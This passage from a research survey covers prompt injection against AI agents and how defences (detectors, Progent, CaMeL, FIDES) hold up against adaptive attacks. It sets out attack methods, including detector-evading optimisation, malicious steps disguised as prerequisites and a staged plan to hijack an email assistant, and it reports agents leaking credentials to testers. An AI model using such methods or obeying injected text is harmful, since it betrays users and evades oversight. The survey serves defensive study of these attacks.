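The 50% also isn't purely an attack success rate, because one-sixth of the sessions had no memo and any leak in them was the model's own mistake. Dong and colleagues caution that their results don't isolate the effect of each level of pressure. They captured the arguments on their own computer and sent nothing, so the experiment shows that models generate unauthorised calls but not that a real application would carry them out.

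### Malicious servers and real products

Song and colleagues tested whether three real catalogues would list a malicious MCP server. They built a weather tool whose code called a disguised but harmless function, and stated in the documentation that the server simulated an attack. All three catalogues listed the server, and one labelled it "safe to use". The researchers removed it afterwards. The catalogues link to code hosted elsewhere, which may help explain why a listing is such weak evidence of safety.

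They also asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel agent from a simulated catalogue of 13, four of which were malicious. Fifteen people picked at least one malicious server. Participants chose about three servers on average, and three random picks would include a malicious one 71% of the time, so they did no better than chance. When participants were told that four servers were malicious, only one person found all four, and eight found none.

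The researchers tested attacks on five models that were current in early 2025. A malicious instruction in a tool's description succeeded 64% of the time on average. When the instruction was meant to make the model misuse a different, trusted tool, it succeeded 52% of the time on average, ranging from 0% on GPT-4o to 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Instructions in outside content that a tool fetched succeeded 81% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B was the hardest model to attack overall, mainly because it was poor at using tools.

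NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* gives more direct evidence from six months of assessments of working company agents by NVIDIA's own security testers. Several agents held the credentials of individual users but accepted requests from anyone authorised on the internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agents, and could often extract them for use elsewhere.

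The testers often only had to claim to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent responded by writing and running a program that gave the testers remote control of its environment. In other cases, the testers altered an agent's memory or instruction files. Where network restrictions kept them from stealing credentials directly, they could often persuade the agent to reveal the credentials in the chat.

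These were security assessments, and the post doesn't report harm to customers. It also doesn't name the agents or say how many resisted, so it can't show how common the problem is. But the assessments and GPT-Red's live attack on the office vending machine show that attacks can make applications misuse their tools outside simulated benchmarks.

NVIDIA recommends limiting each agent to authorised users and matching its permissions to those of the person giving the orders. The testers found agents that ignored unauthorised users much harder to attack. These limits would stop a colleague from using Dana's assistant to read her files, but they wouldn't stop the printing firm, because the assistant is working for Dana, with the permissions she is entitled to, when the firm's email arrives.

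## Combining the families and adapting them to each kind of defence

Every defence for Dana's assistant rests on an assumption, for example that injected text looks like an order. An attacker who knows the assumption can look for a case where it fails.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) sorts defences against indirect injection by where they act. Model-level defences change the model through training. Input-level defences filter or rearrange its input. System-level defences enforce rules outside the model, for instance on tool calls. The first two kinds work only if the assistant's model or a detector model interprets hostile text correctly. System-level defences depend less on that, but someone has to write the right rules.

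### Defences that depend on how a model reads the text

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, all of them model-level or input-level. The table covers all of them except MELON.

| Defence | What it assumes | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking the trusted text keeps the model on the user's task | Search | ASR above 95%, from as low as 1% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeating the user's request does the same | Search | ASR above 95%, from as low as 1% |
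| RPO | A prompt optimised against known jailbreaks stops new ones | Reinforcement learning; gradients | ASR of 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on known jailbreaks covers new ones | Reinforcement learning | ASR of 100% |
| StruQ | Training on known injections covers new ones | Reinforcement learning | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | The same | Search | ASR of 96%, from 2% |
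| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injections look different from ordinary text | Search, with the detector's score | ASR above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | The same | Search, with the detector's score | ASR of 71% |
| Data Sentinel | An injection disrupts a secret test instruction | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |

These rows don't rank the defences, because the researchers mostly kept the benchmark that each defence's developers had used and picked whichever attack seemed most promising. The figures for RPO and Circuit Breakers are shares of HarmBench's harmful behaviours, while the figure for Meta SecAlign is a share of AgentDojo scenarios. Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, which is much easier than getting an agent to send an email.

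Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching both make the user's request more prominent, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. An attacker can get around this by presenting the malicious step as a prerequisite for the request. Participants in the researchers' contest found 178 successful attacks on prompt sandwiching. The attacks that beat the prompt-based defences were of the same types that worked on the same models undefended.

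Training-based defences fail when a new attack differs from the training examples, which is why PIPETTE tries to collect more varied ones.

Detectors have trouble with injections that resemble ordinary office notices, and contestants succeeded 123 times even against the strictest setting. Attacks may succeed less often against PIGuard partly because it blocks so much. *AutoDojo* found that it stopped agents from completing many harmless tasks.

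Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the reply omits the word, the defence flags the text as having hijacked the model. The attacker therefore needs text that redirects the model on the real task but still lets it pass this test, and redefining the task achieved this. The redirected model scored over 80% on the attacker's task, about as well as it did with no defence.

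### Eight agent defences against a gradient attack

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted gradient attacks to eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They assumed white-box access to the agent and the detectors, and knowledge of the prompts. They used 100 test cases and agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. Two of the defences didn't suit the Llama agent, so the researchers tested those only on the Vicuna agent.

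Every adapted attack succeeded in more than 50% of cases. A plain injection succeeded in 56% of cases on undefended Vicuna, and fine-tuning cut that to 12%. The same injection succeeded in 9% of cases on undefended Llama.

The researchers used GCG against four of the defences: a warning in the prompt, delimiters around tool results, a repeat of the user's request, and fine-tuning. They changed GCG's target from a compliant sentence to the start of a call to the attacker's tool. The other four defences took more work to attack.

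One defence was a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable. It caught 65% of the cases with ordinary GCG strings, so the researchers switched to a method that builds more readable text. Another defence paraphrased incoming text, which scrambles a finely tuned string, so they computed a string that the paraphraser would turn into the working attack. Strings not adapted to these two defences succeeded in 8% to 53% of cases, and adapted strings succeeded in 54% to 79%.

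The last two defences were detectors, one a trained classifier and the other a language model asked for a yes or no. Here the attack had two goals: to trigger the tool call and to look harmless. In simplified form, it minimised

loss(x) = −log f(t | x) − log P(benign | x)

where t is the start of the malicious call and the second term measures how suspicious the detector finds x. Suppose one string gives the call a probability of 0.5 but looks benign with a probability of only 0.1. Its loss is about 3.0. A second string gives 0.3 and 0.8, for a loss of about 1.4, so the attacker keeps the second one even though it is less persuasive. On Vicuna, the trained classifier's detection rate fell from 61% to 1%. The language model's fell to zero with both agents.

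Strings tuned for a particular defence usually beat it more often than strings tuned for another. But the attacks influenced only the agent's first action, so when a theft needed one call to read data and a second to send it, the tuned strings did little to improve the second step. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone, so their results don't show how well combined defences would hold up.

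### Rules outside the model

A system-level defence limits what the model can do if the printing firm's email misleads it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of rules that ordinary code checks before each tool call. A rule names a tool and restricts its arguments, and the code blocks any call that no rule allows. For Dana's invoice request, the rules might allow the assistant to search her mailbox, open the firm's email and send mail to accounts. The code would block any attempt to send mail elsewhere, however persuasive the email was.

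Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. If Dana asks the assistant to work through a to-do list, nobody knows which tools it will need until it has read the list. Progent therefore uses a language model to propose new rules as information arrives. A solver then checks whether the new rules would allow any additional calls. If they would, someone must approve the change, unless the operator has set the system to approve or reject all such changes automatically. Proposals that only remove permissions take effect immediately.

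Progent thus guarantees that, without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink. In its developers' AgentDojo tests, 6% of the updates needed approval, and the static ASR fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. But permitted calls can still do harm. For example, an assistant allowed to write to accounts could send them the wrong invoice. An operator who approves every change automatically loses much of the protection, because an injection could then make the model that writes the rules permit more calls.

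Other systems track where data came from. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual labels. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records whether it is secret or who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If one source has the set of permitted readers R₁ and another has R₂, anything derived from both has the readers

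R₁ ∩ R₂

If Dana and the accounts team may read the invoice, and Dana and the lawyers may read the contract, only Dana may read a summary of both.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which is built on these labels. Once untrusted text enters the model's context, FIDES can block consequential actions such as sending mail outside the company. On its own, this rule would stop the assistant from doing much after it had read an email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted results in named variables, which the main model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. If the main model needs information from the contents, such as whether an invoice is overdue, a second, *quarantined* model with no tools reads them and answers in a fixed format.

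With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With the policy checks turned off, attacks got through, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model writes a program from Dana's request alone, before any model reads the email. A quarantined model extracts values from the email when the program needs them. Before a tool runs, code checks where each of its arguments came from. The firm's text can corrupt a value such as an invoice number, but it can't add a step to the program.

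### What the rules leave open and what they cost

These guarantees depend on correct labels and policies. FIDES treats the user's messages and the tool descriptions as trusted, so its guarantee doesn't cover a poisoned description from an MCP server. Hostile text would also be treated as trusted if Dana pasted it into her own request. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the deployed form of FIDES also treats unlabelled data as trusted.

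Some tasks require the assistant to act on untrusted text. If Dana asks it to add any meeting requests to her calendar, the emails have to affect what it does. CaMeL can ask her to approve such actions, but people who see many approval requests may stop reading them. Checking tool calls also doesn't prevent an injected email from producing a misleading summary, which is explicitly outside CaMeL's scope.

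The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels, which leak information indirectly. In one, the attacker triggers an error that stops the program only if a private record contains a certain word. Anyone who can see that the program stopped learns that the record contains the word, even though no tool sent them the record.

CaMeL's effect on task completion varies widely between studies. Its developers reported that an agent using it with OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. *AutoDojo* found that, without an attack, CaMeL reduced task completion with GPT-4o mini from 67% to 26%. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which tests injections that tamper with the user's task, CaMeL kept average attack success rates between 1.0% and 1.7%, but agents completed only about 13%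 of their tasks. Stronger models probably complete more tasks under CaMeL's restrictions, and differences in the tasks and policies also affect the results.

With the same policies in force, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent on GPT-4o and 16% more on o1, because hiding untrusted text left more actions available. But with the policies off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%.

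### An adaptive attack on Progent

Progent's rules are hard to get around with persuasive text, but the language model that proposes them reads the same tool results as the agent. The June 2026 *Adaptive Evaluation* targeted that model, describing the malicious action as a routine, pre-authorised step to try to get the model to permit it. Both the agent and the rule-writing model ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces and ran the test three times.

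| Workplace | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Its milder wording may have helped with the rule writer, but it probably also made the agent less likely to act. So the result is weak evidence that Progent would withstand a better attack, such as one that uses only permitted calls.

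The office suite, which most resembles Dana's assistant, contributed nothing to the comparison because the weak agent ignored every injection there even without a defence. Leaving it out raises the averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

Progent's developers also attacked their own rule writer, simulating a user who approves everything, and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. These results are consistent with LaunchSafe's June evaluation, but LaunchSafe builds its own security products on this approach and describes its results as preliminary.

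In this test, Progent reduced the share of tasks that agents completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the defended runs made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### AutoDojo's comparison

*AutoDojo*, also from June 2026, compares ten defences under the same attack. In each of six rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a ranking of earlier injections, guesses what kind of defence might be active, and writes a new injection. The only feedback is how many user tasks each injection succeeded on, so the attacker is not told which defence is in place. The starting injections come from other attacks, including RL-Hammer, so the method uses a trained attacker's output without training one itself.

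The test covers 57 user tasks from AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel workplaces, and 389 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. The table gives the ASR as a share of pairs, and the share of user tasks the agent completed when not under attack. "Adaptive" means AutoDojo's attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini: static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Tasks completed | GPT-5.4 mini: adaptive ASR | Tasks completed |
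|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| Reminder (prompt) | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% | 2.1% | 80.7% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% | 5.4% | 70.2% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% | 5.1% | 84.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 5.1% | 47.4% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | 2.8% | 50.9% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 4.6% | 71.9% |
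| Progent (system) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.5% | 73.7% |
| DRIFT (system) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| CaMeL (system) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| ROPE (system) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 1.8% | 66.7% |

On GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks succeeded least often against the four system-level defences. PIGuard stopped every static attack, but more than a quarter of the adapted ones succeeded. The gaps were much smaller on GPT-5.4 mini, where few attacks worked even without a defence.

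DRIFT plans the tool calls in advance and uses a language model to check departures from the plan and to remove conflicting instructions. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as the recipient, came from untrusted content. Four researchers worked on both *AutoDojo* and ROPE, so ROPE's strong balance of security and usefulness needs independent confirmation.

*AutoDojo* reports far lower adaptive ASRs than Nasr and colleagues do for some of the same defences. The ASR against spotlighting, for example, was 47% in *AutoDojo* and above 95% in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Nasr and colleagues allowed far more queries, with richer feedback, and tailored each attack to one user task, whereas *AutoDojo*'s attacker had six rounds to find a single injection that worked for many tasks. The lower rate may be closer to what an ordinary attacker would achieve, but a determined one could do better.

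The attack could also have been better fitted to some system-level defences. To save money, the researchers developed injections against Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper model as the checker, then measured success with GPT-4o as the checker. They note that attacks developed on the actual configuration might succeed more often. Rewording an injection doesn't test CaMeL's main assumptions, so its ASR of zero is weak evidence of how it would withstand attacks on its policies or side channels.

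Adaptive attacks succeeded more often when the user's request left more open. *AutoDojo* distinguishes requests that specify everything, requests that leave details to outside content, and requests that leave the choice of action to that content. On GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, the adaptive ASRs were 17%, 31% and 54% respectively. When the action depends on that content, an injection can look like ordinary data and contain nothing a filter would recognise as an instruction. One successful injection was a plausible bill with changed payment details.

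The last figure is the least certain, since only four user tasks were of that kind. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE mostly kept the ASR at or below 11% for all three kinds of request. Progent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception: attacks succeeded in 5 of the 24 most open pairs.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent reduced GPT-4o mini's task completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. With ROPE, the rate was still 43.3%. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of this test because it would have needed many new policies, but cites an earlier evaluation in which CaMeL allowed no attacks but also completed no tasks, which left an attacker little to exploit.

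### One attack built from several methods

Suppose Dana asks her assistant every morning to answer routine messages from suppliers. The printing firm wants the assistant to send a blank test message to the firm's address. An attacker acting for the firm could combine the families in three stages.

The attacker first builds a mock assistant from an open-weight model and a public detector. They try many passages on it and keep those that pass the detector and produce the test message. Since they have the model's weights, they could also use gradients to compare candidates or tune a string.

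Next, the attacker opens an account on the same product and sends the best passages to their own assistant. This gives them text-only access to a system close to Dana's, and they revise each passage according to which component stopped it. This stage corrects for differences between the surrogate and the product.

Last, the attacker chooses which action to request. The rules may block mail to unknown addresses, but answering suppliers is part of the task, so the rules have to allow a reply to the printing firm. The attacker therefore asks for the blank message as a reply. Once the passage works reliably, they put it in an email to Dana.

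GPT-Red's attack on the office vending machine followed a similar path, from practice on a simulation to ordinary shop operations on the live agent.

A defence can interrupt any of these stages. Uniform refusals slow the second stage by hiding which component blocked the text. In the third stage, a narrower rule might let the assistant send only replies that Dana has approved or that follow a fixed template. This would also make the assistant less useful for routine mail.

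### When layers fail together

Suppose a detector misses 10% of a set of injections and the assistant's model acts on 10% of them. If the two are independent, 1% of the injections will get past the detector and work. If the same injections beat both, the figure is 10%. In general,

P(both fail) = P(detector misses) × P(model acts | detector misses)

The second factor matters most and can be much higher than the model's average. These figures are also for an injection picked at random, whereas an attacker picks the passages that beat both layers. If even one passage in a thousand beats both and the attacker can find it, the low average gives Dana little protection.

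Defence layers are most likely to fail together when they check for the same thing. An attack worded as a calm office notice may pass two detectors that both react to commands, and may also persuade the model because it sounds legitimate. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Zhan and colleagues used a joint loss to optimise text against the detector and the agent at once. STACK shows that an attacker can also defeat the layers one after another.

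Two layers give better protection when getting past one makes it harder to get past the other. In one *AutoDojo* experiment, the attacker's ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when it also received PIGuard's scores and the reason each injection had failed. The attacker used this information to write text that passed the filter more easily but was worse at getting the agent to act. The difference is about 18 pairs in a single run, so it may be partly chance. The attack on Progent's rule writer may have failed for a similar reason.

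A rule that code enforces regardless of a text's wording gives more reliable separation. If the assistant may send mail only to certain accounts, no passage can make the code accept another address. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule permits or get someone to change the rule. But this protection weakens if a language model reads the untrusted text and then helps decide what the code allows. DRIFT uses a model this way, and *AutoDojo*'s attack had more than twice the success rate of static attacks against it on GPT-4o mini.

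Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of defences more systematically. They considered 19 attacks and 15 defences at three points in an application: input detectors, changes to the user's prompt, and output detectors. They covered only direct jailbreaks in a single message, with no tools or injected emails.

They first fixed how many attempts each type of attack could make, from 5 to 80, and counted a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeded. Even with no attack, repeating harmful requests raised the share Vicuna complied with from 58% within 5 tries to 98% within 80.

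When any one of several detectors can reject a message, the combination blocks at least as many attacks as its best member, but it also rejects every harmless message that any member rejects. If each of two detectors wrongly rejects 5% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, together they reject 9.75%. Luo and Han therefore eliminated combinations that made the model's ordinary answers much worse, then tested the rest against attacks.

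They conclude that no single defence is best everywhere, and that well-chosen combinations greatly improve safety with little loss of usefulness. Their main comparison used Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are old and easy to attack, but they report that the recommended defences also work on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The study is better evidence about known jailbreaks than about adaptive attackers. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models and didn't redesign them for each combination. They also score a defence by its average reduction in ASR across five representative attacks. A combination that stopped four completely and had no effect on the fifth would score 80%, even though an attacker would use the fifth.

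## How success rates compare across levels of access

An attacker who learns more from each query should need fewer queries and succeed more often. This is hard to check from published attack success rates (ASRs) because two studies rarely measure the same thing. An ASR depends on whether it counts attempts or goals, how many attempts the attacker makes at each goal, the attacker's budget and the judge.

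### From one attempt to many

Suppose each email from the printing firm has a 2% chance of making Dana's assistant send a blank test message. If the firm sends 100 emails and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. Real attempts don't follow this formula, mainly because some goals are much harder than others. Imagine a test with 100 goals in which the attacker always succeeds on two and never on the other 98. The ASR is 2% of attempts, and after 100 attempts at each goal it is still only 2% of goals. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, the formula gives too high a figure, even if the attempts at each goal are independent of one another.

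Attempts at the same goal are often related too. If the model detects a trick, 100 rewordings of it will probably all fail. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts have a better chance than the first.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. That estimate is roughly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100, because in more than a third of cases every attempt failed.

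A tester who has already made many attempts can estimate the ASR for a smaller number without this formula. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, the paper behind the trained attacker IHO, uses the standard method. Suppose the tester made m attempts at one goal and k of them succeeded. The chance that a random selection of n attempts includes at least one success is

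1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all n selected attempts are failures. With ten attempts, one success and a selection of five, it is 126/252, so the estimate is 50%. This makes sense, because the one success is as likely to be among the five selected attempts as among the other five. Putting a 10% success rate into the earlier formula would give 41%.

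The tester makes this estimate for each goal and then averages the results, which preserves the differences in difficulty. The method can't estimate the success rate for more than m attempts. It also ignores the order of the attempts, so it doesn't suit an attacker who revises each attempt based on the result of the last. Such an attacker's first five attempts are usually weaker than five picked at random from the full set.

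Rates per attempt are especially hard to interpret when people write the attacks. In the contest Nasr and colleagues ran, participants eventually broke all 29 scenarios used to compare them with the researchers' automated search. Yet in the challenge with the MELON defence, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of six models. In another challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the PromptGuard detector than without it on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with the detector and 9.3% without it.

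The detector probably didn't help the attackers. Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced participants and repeated submissions distort these figures. Many beginners could lower the success rate, and a few people who kept submitting shorter versions of a working attack could raise it.

Query counts can also be misleading. The researchers' search attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with the spotlighting defence, and the median successful attack took 73.5 queries. That median excludes the scenarios in which the search failed within its 800-query limit. These were more than half of the total, so the median across all scenarios would be above 800.

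Some testers report the cost of finding a successful attack instead of a success rate. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, tested four models with the same collection of publicly documented jailbreak techniques, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

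That last figure is a lower bound for one kind of search. FAR.AI made 1,000 random combinations of the techniques and 500 guided by experts. It describes its standard as deliberately modest. An attacker with a new technique might pay much less.

### Errors by judges, and attacks that exploit them

In a human check of three attacks, including IHO, Limbach and colleagues found that automated judges can overstate the attack success rate by as much as 213%. At that extreme, the reported rate is just over three times the corrected one, for example 94% instead of 30%.

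One of the researchers read a random sample of replies that the automated judge had scored as harmful, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The sample gave an estimate of p, the share of these replies that were really harmful. If the judge accepted K replies for a goal, the researchers estimated the probability that at least one was a real success as

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

and averaged this over all the goals. With p at 30%, a goal with one accepted reply counts as 0.30 of a success, and a goal with five counts as 0.83. The correction is therefore largest where the attacker had only a few accepted replies per goal. This may help explain why the rate fell most for the model with Circuit Breakers, which was hard to attack.

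The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the same feature misled the judge in all five replies, the corrected rate would still be too high. A single reader did the check and looked only at accepted replies, so they couldn't find harmful ones that the judge had missed. IHO still did considerably better than the untrained model it started from.

An attacker trained on a judge's scores learns to exploit the judge's mistakes along with the target's weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues' attacker, for example, scored well against StruQ by repeating a phrase, because the test let it choose both the phrase the model had to output and the text around it. They say they checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none relied on such flaws. In their tests of STACK, an attack on a model with separate detectors, McKenzie and colleagues removed attack text from the model's replies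 before the judge read them, in case it misled the judge too.

The contest's automatic check, which was ordinary code, also failed sometimes, and human judges had to settle appeals. The definition of success also changed within the study. Participants had to get the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, but the paper's main results require only the attacker's. An email that hijacks Dana's assistant but leaves her invoice unsent would therefore count as a success only in the main results.

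### Different attackers on the same target

The best evidence about access comes from studies that keep the target fixed and change what the attacker sees or knows, such as Nasr and colleagues' tests of MELON. MELON compares the tool calls an agent makes on the user's request with those it makes on a request to summarise, so it relies on injected text having the same effect in both runs.

With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, AgentDojo's fixed template succeeded in 23% of scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 76% when the attacker could see the agent's behaviour but did not know about the MELON defence, and in 95% when the attacker also knew about MELON.

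These gains don't show that feedback is generally worth more than knowledge, because nobody tested an attacker who knew how MELON worked but got no feedback. Such an attacker might have thought of an injection that ignores summary requests and written it correctly the first time. The tests used 80 scenarios, so 19 points is about 15 scenarios, and the reported results varied a lot between runs.

McKenzie and colleagues' work on STACK shows how much it can help an attacker to know which component blocked a query. Their main model was Qwen3-14B with its reasoning turned off. Gemma 2, a smaller model with a few examples in its prompt, served as both input and output detector. They set the detectors to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is more than most products could tolerate and gives the defender an advantage. The attacker's goals came from ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent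 use. An attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the reply its highest harmfulness score.

The best static attack, which rewrites each request using common forms of persuasion, succeeded on none of the requests in 40 attempts each. With the same number of attempts, the researchers succeeded on 71% of requests when they could see which component had blocked each query, and on 33% when they prepared the attack on a surrogate system with different detectors.

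The gap between 33% and 71% is only a rough measure of the value of feedback. The 71% comes from the best of four finished attacks, which varied in strength. The transfer attack used only 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 507 for the attack with feedback. It also relied on some access to the target, because the researchers saved time by checking candidates against the target's individual components. A real attacker without that access would have to test combinations on the whole system or accept a lower success rate.

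McKenzie and colleagues expect their transfer attack to fail against detectors that check a reply while the model is still generating it. But where the attack works, it sends few queries to the live target, so monitoring is less likely to catch it.

In 2026, Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute defeated strong deployed detectors using only yes/no feedback, though their attack took hundreds of thousands of queries and raised many flags.

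An attacker who can read replies can use them to improve the next attempt. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests this in 21 scenarios. One language model attacks another for 15 rounds and reads each reply before writing its next attempt. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds, so the attacker can't gradually weaken its resistance. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0% to 1% counting only the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% over all 15 rounds.

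The scenarios, models and scoring were the same in both counts, but in the second the attacker had more attempts as well as feedback. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. Extra attempts could therefore explain much of the increase if the true first-round rate was near 1%, but very little if it was near zero. Testing fifteen independent attempts by an attacker who sees no replies would help separate the two effects.

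Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% on GPT-5.4, which the researchers treat as equivalent. In one scenario, however, the rates were 60% on Opus and 7% on GPT-5.4. The published transcripts work out to 15 runs per scenario for each defending model, so these rates represent about nine successes on Opus and one on GPT-5.4.

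### Single prompts and conversations

Cisco compared single-prompt attacks with attacks over longer conversations on 15 closed models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the main results. The attacker was the person chatting with the model, so these attacks were closer to jailbreaks, though the article calls them prompt injections.

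The attack success rate on GPT-5.4 was 2.7% with single prompts and 24.7% with multi-turn conversations. It rose from 3.6% to 16.2% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 18.1% to 73.3% on Gemini 3 Pro. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models also found rates two to ten times higher in conversations than with single prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

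Part of the difference again comes from the number of attempts. Cisco's 1,456 conversations contained 6,986 prompts, or about five each. If each prompt had an independent 3.6% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 17% of the time, which is about the rate for conversations with Opus. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 13%, about half the reported rate, so building up to a request seems to have helped against that model. This is only a rough check, because the single prompts and the conversations weren't matched pairs.

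On three of Amazon's Nova models, single prompts succeeded more often than conversations. On Nova Micro, the rates were 64.9% and 30.9%. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also send a single prompt and stop, so being able to converse can't make the attacker weaker. The conversations must have used less effective prompts for that model, or differed in some other way.

The target model's settings affected the attack success rate as much as the form of attack did. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. A comparison between attackers is therefore valid only if the target's settings also stay the same.

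### Repeated injections in system cards

Developers now publish some attack success rates for repeated attempts in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. In these figures, the model stays the same while the number of attempts varies.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, also separates results by application, which had a much greater effect than safeguards did. VentureBeat reports that injections never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

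In July 2026, Anthropic reported lower attack success rates for Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. The attack success rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

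A browser agent based on Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The true success rate could still be above zero. If attacks worked in 2.3% of similar scenarios, a random sample of 129 would have about a 5% chance of containing no successes.

Success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol depend heavily on the attacker. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeds in only 0.05% of its direct injection attempts against the model. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would have less than a 1% chance of at least one success, far below the 20% on Gray Swan's benchmark, so the number of attempts can't explain the gap. OpenAI had trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, while the benchmark used indirect injections from another source. The 20% figure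 was also published by Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the comparison.

Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection rate, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These results aren't necessarily comparable with those in Anthropic's July card, because Gray Swan may have changed the attacks or scenarios.

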